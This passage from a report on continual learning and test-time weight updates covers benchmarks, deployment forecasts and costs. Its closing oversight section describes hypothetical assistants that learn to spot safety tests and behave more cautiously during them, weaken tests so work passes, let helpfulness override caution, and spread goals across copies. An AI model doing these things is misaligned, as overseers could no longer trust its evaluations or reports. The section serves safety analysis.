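| 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| 32,000 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% |

This is a fair comparison with ordinary long context because both copies had full attention and the same training text. At 64,000 tokens, the updates also raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 2.1 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.7. However, YaRN, a standard method for extending context, raised the Qwen model's score by 13.4 points without any updates, and the updates then added only 1.2 more.

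Feng and colleagues measured reading speed and peak memory in models with 4 billion parameters and described the overhead as negligible. Training on 35 billion tokens is a larger expense, about $1,750 under the earlier assumptions about chip speed and price. Attention over such long inputs would multiply that several times. A developer already planning to train the model on long texts would pay most of this anyway.

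The gains may depend on that amount of training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* reran In-Place TTT on four models with only 0.1 to 2 billion training tokens each, and all four averaged 1.7 to 8.5 points below the released models. On three of the models, training on the same text without updates lowered the average by a similar amount, and adding the updates changed it by between −2.0 and +1.8 points, so the updates weren't the main cause.

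The paper's own variant, which uses the model's next internal state as the value, did better, gaining 2.9 to 4.1 points over the released models. It also restores the original weights after every test question. On questions about real documents, the largest gain was 5.6 points, from 25.6% to 31.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 215. The starting score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

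The same experiments included a method that takes 32 gradient steps on the prompt with no preparatory training. It changed the average by between −4.7 and +0.6 points. So the preparation seems to matter, although even with it the improvement is only a few points.

### Short texts

The benefit nearly disappears with short inputs. *GradLev* describes a model that updates its weights after every token. This would normally make training very slow, because each update has to wait for the previous one. GradLev therefore adds a helper network that predicts the gradients for all the tokens at once. The training software applies the predicted updates, calculates the gradients that result, and uses the difference to correct the helper. The developer removes the helper before release, and the deployed model calculates its own gradients.

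The experiment compared three models with 300 million parameters, each trained on 29.5 billion tokens. The model with fixed weights averaged 50.77% on eight tests, one that updated every 256 tokens averaged 50.81%, and the third, GradLev, averaged 50.99%. The 95% interval for the difference between GradLev and the fixed model runs from −0.42 to +0.86 points, so the results don't show that either is better on these tests. GradLev predicted text slightly better, but its helper made the network about 12% larger during training. With the same amount of compute, the fixed model could have trained on more text.

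This was a weak test of what updates can do, because only the last MLP layer changed, the context held just 1,024 tokens, and many test questions ended before the model that updated every 256 tokens had made its first update. However, those conditions are realistic for a product with short questions.

### Why exact details disappear

Beyond its attention window of about 8,000 tokens, TTT-E2E has only its updated weights to rely on. Tandon and colleagues tested its recall by hiding a passkey in a long text and asking for it at the end:

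| Text length in tokens | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Same window, no updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 26% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 7% |

The window covers half of a 16,000-token text, a quarter of a 32,000-token text and about 6% of a 128,000-token one. TTT-E2E's scores match these fractions almost exactly. Apparently, it finds the passkey only when the passkey is inside the window, and the updated weights don't help. With a long random identifier in place of the passkey, TTT-E2E scored 3% at 128,000 tokens, while full attention scored 64%.

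Tandon and colleagues explain that their method works by compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant. A passkey is irrelevant by design, since knowing it doesn't help predict the surrounding text, and the outer loop rewards only prediction. The passkey probably also has little effect on the weights, because each update averages the gradients of about a thousand tokens. Full attention can look up the passkey in its cache, even if it occurred only once. A coding assistant built like TTT-E2E might learn a repository's style but forget the one line that gives a port number.

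Changing what the outer loop rewards can improve recall. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, further trained three models with compact memories on simulated worlds in which objects move and the simulator tracks their locations. For the two main models, each question about an object comes only after at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 other changes. If a key moved from the pantry to the bedroom, the right answer is the bedroom, so the model has to learn to revise facts as well as keep them. Each question runs on a temporary copy of the model's state, so the answer never enters the main text.

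On BABILong, which hides the facts needed for simple reasoning in long texts, a 760-million-parameter model scored 31.1% after this training and 25.6% after training on the same events without questions. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 22.5% and 21.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment didn't test training with questions asked immediately, so practice at answering questions may explain part of the gain. The memory lasts only for the current sequence.

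### Searching for one good solution

Updates have produced their most impressive results on single problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model on one problem while it tries to solve it. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps an archive of earlier solutions. In each round it picks promising ones, has the model try to improve them, scores the results, and updates a LoRA adapter to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

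Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which is the wrong target when only the best attempt counts. TTT-Discover instead maximises a quantity equivalent, for a fixed β, to

(1/β) × log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the objective favours the best results. Suppose a cautious strategy always scores 1, and a risky one scores 3 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. The averages are 1 and 0.3, so ordinary reinforcement learning would prefer the cautious strategy. With β = 2, the objective gives the cautious strategy 1 and the risky one 1.86. The method adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one provides too little signal later.

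A run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. That is about two cents per attempt. The method set records on almost every problem the team tried:

| Problem | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Chip program for a protein model, on an H100 | 1,371 microseconds | 1,161 microseconds |
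| The same task on an older A100 chip | 4,531 microseconds | 2,198 microseconds |
| Programming contest score | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the original model 25,600 independent attempts at each problem as a baseline. This matches TTT-Discover's amount of sampling but not its total compute, since TTT-Discover also updates the weights.

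Training a smaller model can reduce the cost. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) split the work between a small guide model that learns to propose changes and a large frozen model that writes the program. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, training an 8-billion-parameter guide for gpt-oss-120b scored 83.19, compared with 83.72 for training gpt-oss-120b itself, and cost about 58% less.

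A better frozen model can make up for the lack of updates. CORAL, a search system that doesn't change any weights, scored 83.80 on the same puzzle with the newer model GLM-5.2, about the same as TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b. Jiang and colleagues reached 91.89 by adding a trained guide to GLM-5.2, which suggests the updates still help a stronger model. But CORAL had a 12-hour limit and the guided system made 3,840 attempts, so the 8-point lead doesn't show how much the updates would help with equal compute.

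After the search, the developer can save the resulting program or mathematical construction to a file and has no further use for the adapted weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that their model only has to solve the given problem and needn't get better at anything else. A coding assistant could use such a run to speed up one slow function, but it would learn nothing lasting about the company.

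*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, aims at more general learning. The model generates its own training data from new material and updates its weights on that data. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that this can improve task performance, but point out that it leaves personal memory untested. Personal memory might involve a preference that a user mentions casually, only once, and then corrects a week later.

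### Remembering what a user said once

Song and colleagues sort the evidence for such methods into three levels. At the lowest level, a model predicts the current text better or does better in the field it is adapting to. At the middle level, it stores or absorbs information in its weights in some form. At the strictest level, something a user said once must change the model's behaviour after the original text has left the context. Depending on the claim, the test should also include a rephrased question, a delay, a correction, and a check that unrelated answers haven't changed.

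The audit screened 41 papers available by April 2026 and classified 24 of them. Ten belonged at the lowest level or on its upper boundary, and eight at the middle level. The other six were benchmarks that define the strictest tests without showing that any weight update passes them. None of the 18 papers on methods reached the strictest level. One person did all the classifying, and the boundary between the lowest and middle levels isn't sharp, since the audit places TTT-E2E at the lowest level in one passage and at the middle level in another. But no method was close enough to the strictest level for these limitations to change the finding that none reached it. Kim and Kothari's September 2026 work doesn't reach that level either, because it tests delay and correction but not memory that outlasts the sequence.

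Song and colleagues also ran an experiment to show why the levels matter. They invented access codes that no model could have seen and gave Qwen3 models one sentence containing each code. They trained the model on the sentence for a single step, changing only a LoRA adapter. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, with different wording, and after a delay.

| Model size | Fall in loss on the sentence | Fall in loss on the answer | Correct answers |
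|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0 of 48 |
| 4 billion | 1.22 | 0.53 | 0 of 48 |
| 8 billion | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 of 48 |

Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a fall of 0.5 multiplies the probability by about 1.65. If the right continuation had a probability of 0.001 before the update, it has about 0.00165 afterward. The model writes the most likely continuation at each point, so the update can lower the loss without changing the answer. Smaller tests with preferences and procedures had the same outcome.

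A single step is very weak training, so this result doesn't show that weights can't hold such facts. A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 73% for direct questions and 54% for rephrased ones, but it also cut the model's pass rate on checks of unrelated material from 98% to 10%. Longer training with varied wording and replay might preserve more, as might a different learning rule, but the experiment tested neither and used only one family of models. The zeros mainly refute the assumption that a lower loss means the model has learned a fact it can use.

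Storing facts as text worked better than updating the model, with some exceptions. When a simple keyword search retrieved the right sentence, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered all 48 questions correctly. In 72 cases where a later sentence corrected an earlier code, the one-step update never produced either code, while a memory that replaced the old entry gave the corrected code and not the old one 68 times. Keyword search failed completely when the stored text included misleading paraphrases, or both old and current versions of a fact, so a product would need a better search method or a rule for deleting old entries. These tests gave each method the same facts and questions but didn't equalise the resources each method used.

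### Which updates repay their cost

Keeping a fact in context costs very little. At the 70 cents per million tokens in Willison's example, a 30-token preference costs about $21 for a million readings. If an update stored the preference perfectly and checking the changed weights cost $400, as in the earlier example, the update would break even after about 19 million readings. Storing a thousand such facts in one update would lower this to about 19,000 readings, which a busy company could reach. For now, though, the update strong enough to store an access code also damages most of the unrelated answers. A file is the better choice for a fact or preference stated once.

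Updates that compress long inputs are worthwhile only in certain products. In-Place TTT scores a few points higher on long inputs, but it keeps full attention, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed to read them. It makes most sense for a developer that already plans a long-context training stage. A product that reads enough long text could save enough compute to offset TTT-E2E's extra training. If that product needs exact names and numbers, though, the developer would have to add a tool that searches the original text for them.

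Extra training most clearly pays off now when it is used to search for a single solution. The chip program that TTT-Discover found for the H100 runs in 15% less time than the best human-written version. At $3 per chip-hour, a $500 run recovers its cost on work that would have taken the older program about 1,100 chip-hours. A large service could use that much in a day. If only one search in four succeeded, the break-even point would rise to about 4,400 chip-hours, which is still modest. The return depends on having an automatic test that measures what the customer wants, and on using the solution many times.

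## Forecasts of when continually learning systems will be deployed

Whether a developer should spend money now to prepare a model for weight updates depends partly on when customers will want them. The work may pay off within a few product generations if learning on the job reaches ordinary products in 2028, but today's models will be long out of service if it arrives in the mid-2030s. Published forecasts range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about research, but much of it arises because people use the same name for different achievements.

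### What each forecaster would count as success

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His test is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel, his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but noted that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He also expected a broken early version first, because developers have good reason to release anything new quickly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that developers would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years, until sometime between late 2030 and late 2035.

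Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's first essay in June 2025, giving a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He argues that AI will first learn to write software better than any person, which will speed up AI research. An innovation that feels like it belongs in 2032 would then arrive later in the same year.

In *AI 2027*, the leading model trains almost continuously by early 2027, and its weights change every day. That date is part of a story, and it is earlier than Kokotajlo's own median forecast. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the authors, the story's pace matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. The team still thought the story's timing was close to the most likely year, which comes before the median when a forecast has a long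 tail of late dates.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents need about another decade of work, one of the longest estimates. That includes time to fix several faults, such as weak computer use and the lack of continual learning. Willison points out that Karpathy means an agent you would hire like an employee or an intern. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz reports that Karpathy based the figure on intuition from 15 years of watching predictions. Mowshowitz thinks a decade is far too long for useful agents, though less strange if Karpathy means full general intelligence. Transformer quotes Karpathy as saying that continual learning is only "three or four or five" big papers away, so his estimate for agents is a poor guide to when continual learning will be solved.

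Some forecasts of continual learning are too vague to score. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected in December 2025 that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026, but he didn't define satisfying. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in mid-2025 that the problem is less difficult than it seems, but gave no date. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, says that widely deployed learning agents may come "soon".

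In February 2026, Mowshowitz expected skills and context to solve most of the problem, well enough for practical purposes, and thought this would be clear within the year. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI made a similar forecast in August 2025. He thought language models would never learn the way people do, but that with more context and computing power, their use of memory would start to seem magical within 18 months, or by February 2027.

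A 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, with nine published responses, found little agreement. Of the seven who estimated the chance of widespread continually learning agents within three years, five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. Four of six respondents thought the first transformative AI systems would more likely than not learn continually. The organisers defined a transformative system as one able to do the work of most full-time jobs in the world, or work that earns more than half of the world's wages. The two results are compatible if such systems are more than three years away.

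On every forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. The seven respondents weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, five out of seven would be consistent with anything from 29% to 96% of all such researchers. The individual comments are more informative. One respondent who answered 40% would have said 65% for working prototypes kept out of wide use by cost, reliability or security. Another expected the wait to last 10 to 15 years, and a third thought the survey's definition was too loose to make any forecast.

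### The same product under different definitions

Suppose a programmer corrects Claude Code for using the wrong date library. The agent writes a note, reads it at the start of the next session and uses the right library from then on. Transformer defines learning as a change to a model's weights, so the agent has learned nothing by that definition. Gradient Flow's definition covers any deployed system that makes lasting improvements through use, as long as a person or program tests each change for harm to existing abilities. The agent meets that definition once somebody has checked the note for such harm.

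Cursor's Composer, whose weights change with live use, gets different verdicts:

| Definition of success | Claude Code with saved notes | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Use changes the weights (Transformer) | No | Yes |
| Use leads to a lasting, checked improvement of any kind (Gradient Flow) | Yes, if somebody checks the notes | Yes |
| Lasting updates teach new abilities efficiently, without serious forgetting (the 2026 survey) | Disputed, because only files change | Doubtful, because each update takes billions of tokens |
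| The system learns one job as well as a person would in six months (Patel) | Not shown | Not shown, and every user gets the same version |

People could therefore agree about everything these two products do and still disagree about whether continual learning arrived in 2026 or is ten years away. Two of the survey's respondents ran into the same problem when they read its definition as requiring weight updates, which would exclude a model that writes skills for itself.

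Some definitions are stricter still. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem it is trying to solve. Composer would meet neither requirement, because Cursor's engineers decide what data to collect and what to reward.

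Mowshowitz and Patel differ mostly because they use different definitions: Mowshowitz's forecast could come true in full without any system passing the video-editor test. Patel and Kokotajlo gave dates four years apart for the same achievement because they disagree about how fast research will go.

### Forecasts due by the end of 2026

Cursor's Composer is the clearest example of a deployed language model whose weights keep learning. As of March 2026, Cursor was deploying a new version as often as every five hours. It first used the method on its Tab model. Jackson and colleagues need a short cycle so that each update learns from the current version's behaviour. Training on older data would be more likely to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

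They also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are useful for a product with so many users, but an assistant that gets to know one client's business over six months would require much more progress.

Composer's live learning also hasn't removed the need for new models. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and, by May 2026, Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, both started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and the newer version improved through more training and harder practice tasks. A new version that starts from an outside base model loses what earlier versions learned from live use unless the developer trains it in again.

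Companies outside the language-model business also use the term "continual learning". Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) announced a feature that MVTec, which makes machine-vision software for factories, sells as continual learning. The feature adapts models to changing production conditions. Such systems recognise parts and defects, so they provide little evidence about when an AI will learn an office job.

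Given this record, Douglas's forecast looks unfulfilled if he meant weight updates that let a model learn a job, and only a few weeks of 2026 remain. In August, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described this as a future development. Douglas's case is much better if he would count good notes and long context as continual learning. Developers may also be further ahead in private. Patel says Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June, so a model that learned on the job could exist for months before outsiders heard of it.

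Research at the start of the year didn't suggest that a solution was close. Transformer reported that AI researchers had hailed two new designs as forerunners of continual learning. One of them, Google's Nested Learning, divides a network into layers that update quickly and layers that stay stable. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said that his results might be enough for continual learning but that he doubted it.

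Patel's prediction for 2026 was roughly right. Cursor's Composer is the sort of partial progress he described, although Cursor calls the method real-time reinforcement learning and is better known for its code editor than for frontier research. Mowshowitz's forecast has been largely right in substance, at least in programming, where files and skills are now ordinary tools. He was wrong that the matter would be clear within the year, because in August Patel still thought an AI couldn't do a whole job if it had to rely on text files from session to session.

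The daily model updates forecast in *AI 2027* are due within months. Composer is already updated more than once a day, but the scenario describes the world's leading model learning from its own solutions to difficult tasks inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know by the forecast date whether that has happened.

### Long tasks with frozen weights

Leading models have improved very quickly while each model's weights stayed fixed after release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable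 answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

The trend seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, many of which are estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). On METR's new tasks, her January forecast now looks close.

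Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, or 39 times the current horizon. Reaching it takes 5.3 more doublings, so at 3.6 months each the trend would get there around June 2028. If the estimate of today's horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only four months. This simple extrapolation supports people who doubt that continual learning is necessary, because a model that can complete a six-month project from a written brief would be very useful even if it forgot everything afterwards. Mowshowitz argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models without continual learning could still transform the economy, because people would build tools and working methods around what the models can do.

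But a six-month task is different from six months in a job. METR's tasks have to come with everything a model needs to finish them, and a program or an examiner has to be able to score the results. Patel's editor, by contrast, spends six months picking up preferences that nobody wrote down. Patel estimated in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because companies couldn't teach the models to fit the work.

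Results on less tidy work give his side some support. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, came close, though a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. So models are improving at judgement too, without any learning on the job. METR has few such tasks, however, and can't yet estimate how quickly models are improving.

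The gap looks larger inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal summarizes the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. If the same gap applied to the six-month extrapolation and stayed constant, it would delay the date by about a year and a half, to around the end of 2029. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would delay the date further.

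Missing context is a plausible cause of the gap, since employees know much about their projects that they never put in a request. But vague instructions and strict reviewers could also cause it, and better notes might close much of it. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that frozen models are already good enough, but it doesn't show that only weight updates would help.

### Whether faster research brings the date forward

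Kokotajlo's date depends on AI speeding up AI research, and evidence from late 2026 supports him on this point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate properly.

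In December 2025, Patel estimated that human-level learning would take 5 to 10 years. If all of that progress came twice as fast, human-level learning would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's even-odds date of late 2028 is near the early end of that range. If the progress came three times as fast, the range would be August 2027 to spring 2029.

Patel would reject this calculation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could work out an algorithm that people have failed to find for most of a century. METR's finding answers part of this objection, because models with frozen weights evidently can speed up research considerably. But much of that help may consist of writing code and running experiments faster, which is most useful to somebody who already has a promising idea.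 If progress on general capability scores doubles, progress on this problem may therefore speed up much less.

### How costs would speed or delay adoption

Faster research also works against Kokotajlo's forecast in one way, because it leaves a company less time to recover the cost of changing a model's weights before the next upgrade. With a new base model every four months and a one-month delay for retraining, the company gets three months of use from each retraining. If the interval shrinks to two months, it gets one month. Rapid progress could therefore make learning in weights possible sooner but give companies less reason to pay for it, unless the cost of retraining falls at the same pace.

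That condition is easy to meet in factories. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at older ones still in production, and the machines generated too much data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. An office assistant can usually be replaced by a better general-purpose model within months or given past data as context, but a maintenance model has no such successor and can't read five years of sensor data as context.

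Serving costs favour large customers, because a provider saves money by running many requests through the same weights at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to use its chips fully. A company with its own full copy of the weights and 240 streams would pay roughly ten times the lowest cost per token, assuming each step takes about the same time either way. Patel estimates a hundredfold penalty or more for a single user. LoRA adapters avoid most of this extra cost, so adoption among small firms depends on whether an adapter can hold what the model needs to learn.

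Longer tasks could slow learning. Composer's users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, which makes a five-hour cycle possible. As agents take on work that lasts for hours, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result. A product with Cursor's traffic can still collect enough feedback, but a firm with twenty employees would wait much longer for each useful update.

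Providers have commercial reasons to deploy continual learning early. Today a customer can start a project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's. Patel expects this to change once a model has months of experience with a client, because the client would have to train any replacement from scratch. He thinks providers could then charge higher margins, and that they may subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions or refuse their best models to those who don't. The more cautious customers will see the risk of lock-in and stay with files they can take elsewhere. Adoption could therefore come earlier where the provider, rather than the client, pays for the learning. The cost of checking a model that keeps changing would delay adoption in either case.

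Gradient Flow expects weight updates to take hold first in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback, which fits these conditions. Coding and customer support are the obvious candidates. Patel's video editor is nearly the opposite, with one client, little feedback and no automatic test, so even a working method could take years to become available for that job at a reasonable price.

### Signs that would move the forecasts

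The most informative sign would be a leading developer selling weight updates for individual customers at a published price, since this would settle both whether the method works and whether it pays. Composer's shared updates don't provide that evidence. Other developments would shift particular forecasts:

| Observation | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cursor or a competitor sells versions trained for single organisations, and clients renew | Earlier dates for weight updates in coding |
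| Providers offer discounts in return for training on a client's sessions | Earlier adoption, starting with large companies |
| An assistant improves for six months at work like editing, beyond what a copy with good notes can do | Strong support for Patel's view of what is missing |
| Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google catch up with METR's while weights stay frozen | Less need for weight updates, as Mowshowitz expects |
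| Those horizons stall while benchmark scores keep rising | More reason to invest in learning on the job |
| AI research at Anthropic speeds up well beyond twofold | Dates closer to Kokotajlo's |
| New base models arrive less often | A stronger business case for changing weights |
| Cursor gives up live updates, or slows them to a few a year | Later dates, even for work with plentiful feedback |

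## What learning after release adds to the work of oversight

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it refuses dangerous requests, how much it could help an attacker, and whether the code it writes is secure. Customers can rely on the results only if the model they use behaves like the one the developer tested, which is a reasonable assumption while the weights and files stay the same. Once a model learns from use, somebody has to keep checking it, and the cost of those checks reduces the savings expected from faster learning.

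### Why the tests assume a fixed model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Developers update their products in separate steps and test each new version. A government institute therefore evaluates a fixed model, and its findings hold until the next release. Cursor's Composer still follows this order despite its five-hour cycle, because each version stays the same until another replaces it.

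Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system's answer to a request x as a draw from a distribution

p(answer | z, x)

where z is everything the system has stored, including its weights, its memory files and the current conversation. Tests before release measure behaviour at the starting state, z₀. A frozen system answers every request from z₀, so the results apply to all users at any time. A system that learns has moved to some other state zₜ by the time a customer uses it, and each customer may have a different one. Developers also calibrate their filters and monitors at z₀. A monitor can then raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, or miss kinds of failure that didn't exist at release.

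Documentation has the same problem. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card whose results apply only to one released checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to evaluate it again and replace the card. A company that fine-tunes twice a year could do this, but a model that changes every day would need a new card each day.

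### How a coding assistant could outgrow its tests

The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

Some of those users are security researchers with good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities. After six months, CodeBot may know much more about exploiting them, and the original report would then understate how much it could help an attacker. Other users, most of them with honest purposes, object when it refuses a request. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it will probably refuse less often, even without an attack. It might also learn to recognise the formal wording and systematic probing of a safety test,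 and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary work.

These scenarios are hypothetical. The one about tests is the most troublesome because it would undermine the obvious solution of testing again. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the related concern that a model could overfit to tests it takes repeatedly, especially if it learns from every interaction. Pacchiardi and colleagues would switch learning off during each test. This prevents the model from learning from the test, but it doesn't help if the model has already learned elsewhere what tests look like.

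### What makes the burden large or small

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on continual learning, distinguishes updates by how far they can move a system from the version its developer tested, whether people can read them, and whether many copies share them. A 200-line instruction file for one company is bounded, readable and private. Nightly changes to all the weights, based on every customer's sessions, have none of these properties. A LoRA adapter for one client falls in between because it is small and removable, but nobody can read it.

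The number of models and the frequency of updates matter just as much. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and if each check cost 150 dollars, checking them all would cost 108 million dollars a day. At the same price, a product that ships one shared version every five hours would need about 263,000 dollars of checks a year, for about 1,750 versions. Sharing updates therefore makes checking much cheaper per customer, but any fault the check misses reaches every customer.

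Even with a large budget, it is difficult to test the effects of long use before release. Evaluators can fill a system's memory with invented notes, but months of real work produce chains of cause and effect that are hard to invent. Suppose an assistant notes in its second month that a reviewer dislikes long test files, and starts writing shorter ones. In the fourth month a bug gets through, and the assistant responds by adding checks that send more data to an outside service. Its state now depends on the reviewer's reactions to its earlier work, so unrelated notes wouldn't reproduce it.

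Evaluators can examine the deployed assistant at intervals instead, though this takes a lot of work. They can also skip the simulation and hope that ordinary tests carry over, which is more reasonable, according to the series, when updates are readable and bounded. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the order of events, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It also warns that a simulated user's trust or distress doesn't establish that real people would react the same way. This limits tests of a companion chatbot more than tests of a coding assistant, whose output a program can often check.

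Some developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, but a model that keeps learning after release can still pick it up. A malicious customer could supply it one item at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete fine-tuning dataset that the provider can scan at once.

### How goals might change

Changes in what a system tries to achieve are harder to test for than changes in what it knows. The 2026 series describes three ways such changes can happen. The most straightforward is that the developer no longer chooses the training material. A developer can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour, but the system's work after release may still reward it. A coding assistant that is rewarded whenever the tests pass could learn to weaken the tests.

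Another route is value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat several separate values as cases of one simpler and broader value. For example, an assistant told to be both helpful and cautious may find that these conflict and conclude that helpfulness should take priority. If it has lasting memory, it can save that conclusion and apply it to everything it does afterwards.

Goals could also spread between copies. If many agents share a memory, one agent's conclusion can reach all the others, and the conclusions most likely to spread are those that lead agents to influence future copies. One disadvantage of readable files is that an agent that stores everything it has learned in text can copy itself more easily than one that would have to copy its weights.

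The last two routes rest mainly on argument. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, the survey of safety researchers that supplied some of the deployment forecasts, eight of nine respondents expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to change the goals of early transformative systems significantly. The series suggests that stronger character training before release might keep an agent's goals stable, and that a developer could repeat a little of that training with each update. The route through rewards has better support, because experiments have produced small examples of it.

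### Safety after further fine-tuning

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on harmless code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. They then gave the models 240 harmful requests. Both models complied more often than before the fine-tuning, averaged over all six possible orders of the three tasks. The result depended on the order, and much of the variation appeared after the last task, so a check after the first task could have given the wrong impression of how often the final model would comply.

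They also tested two ways of preventing the damage, using 500 extra examples alongside the 5,000 for each task. The training loss was

L = L_task + β L_safe + α L_match

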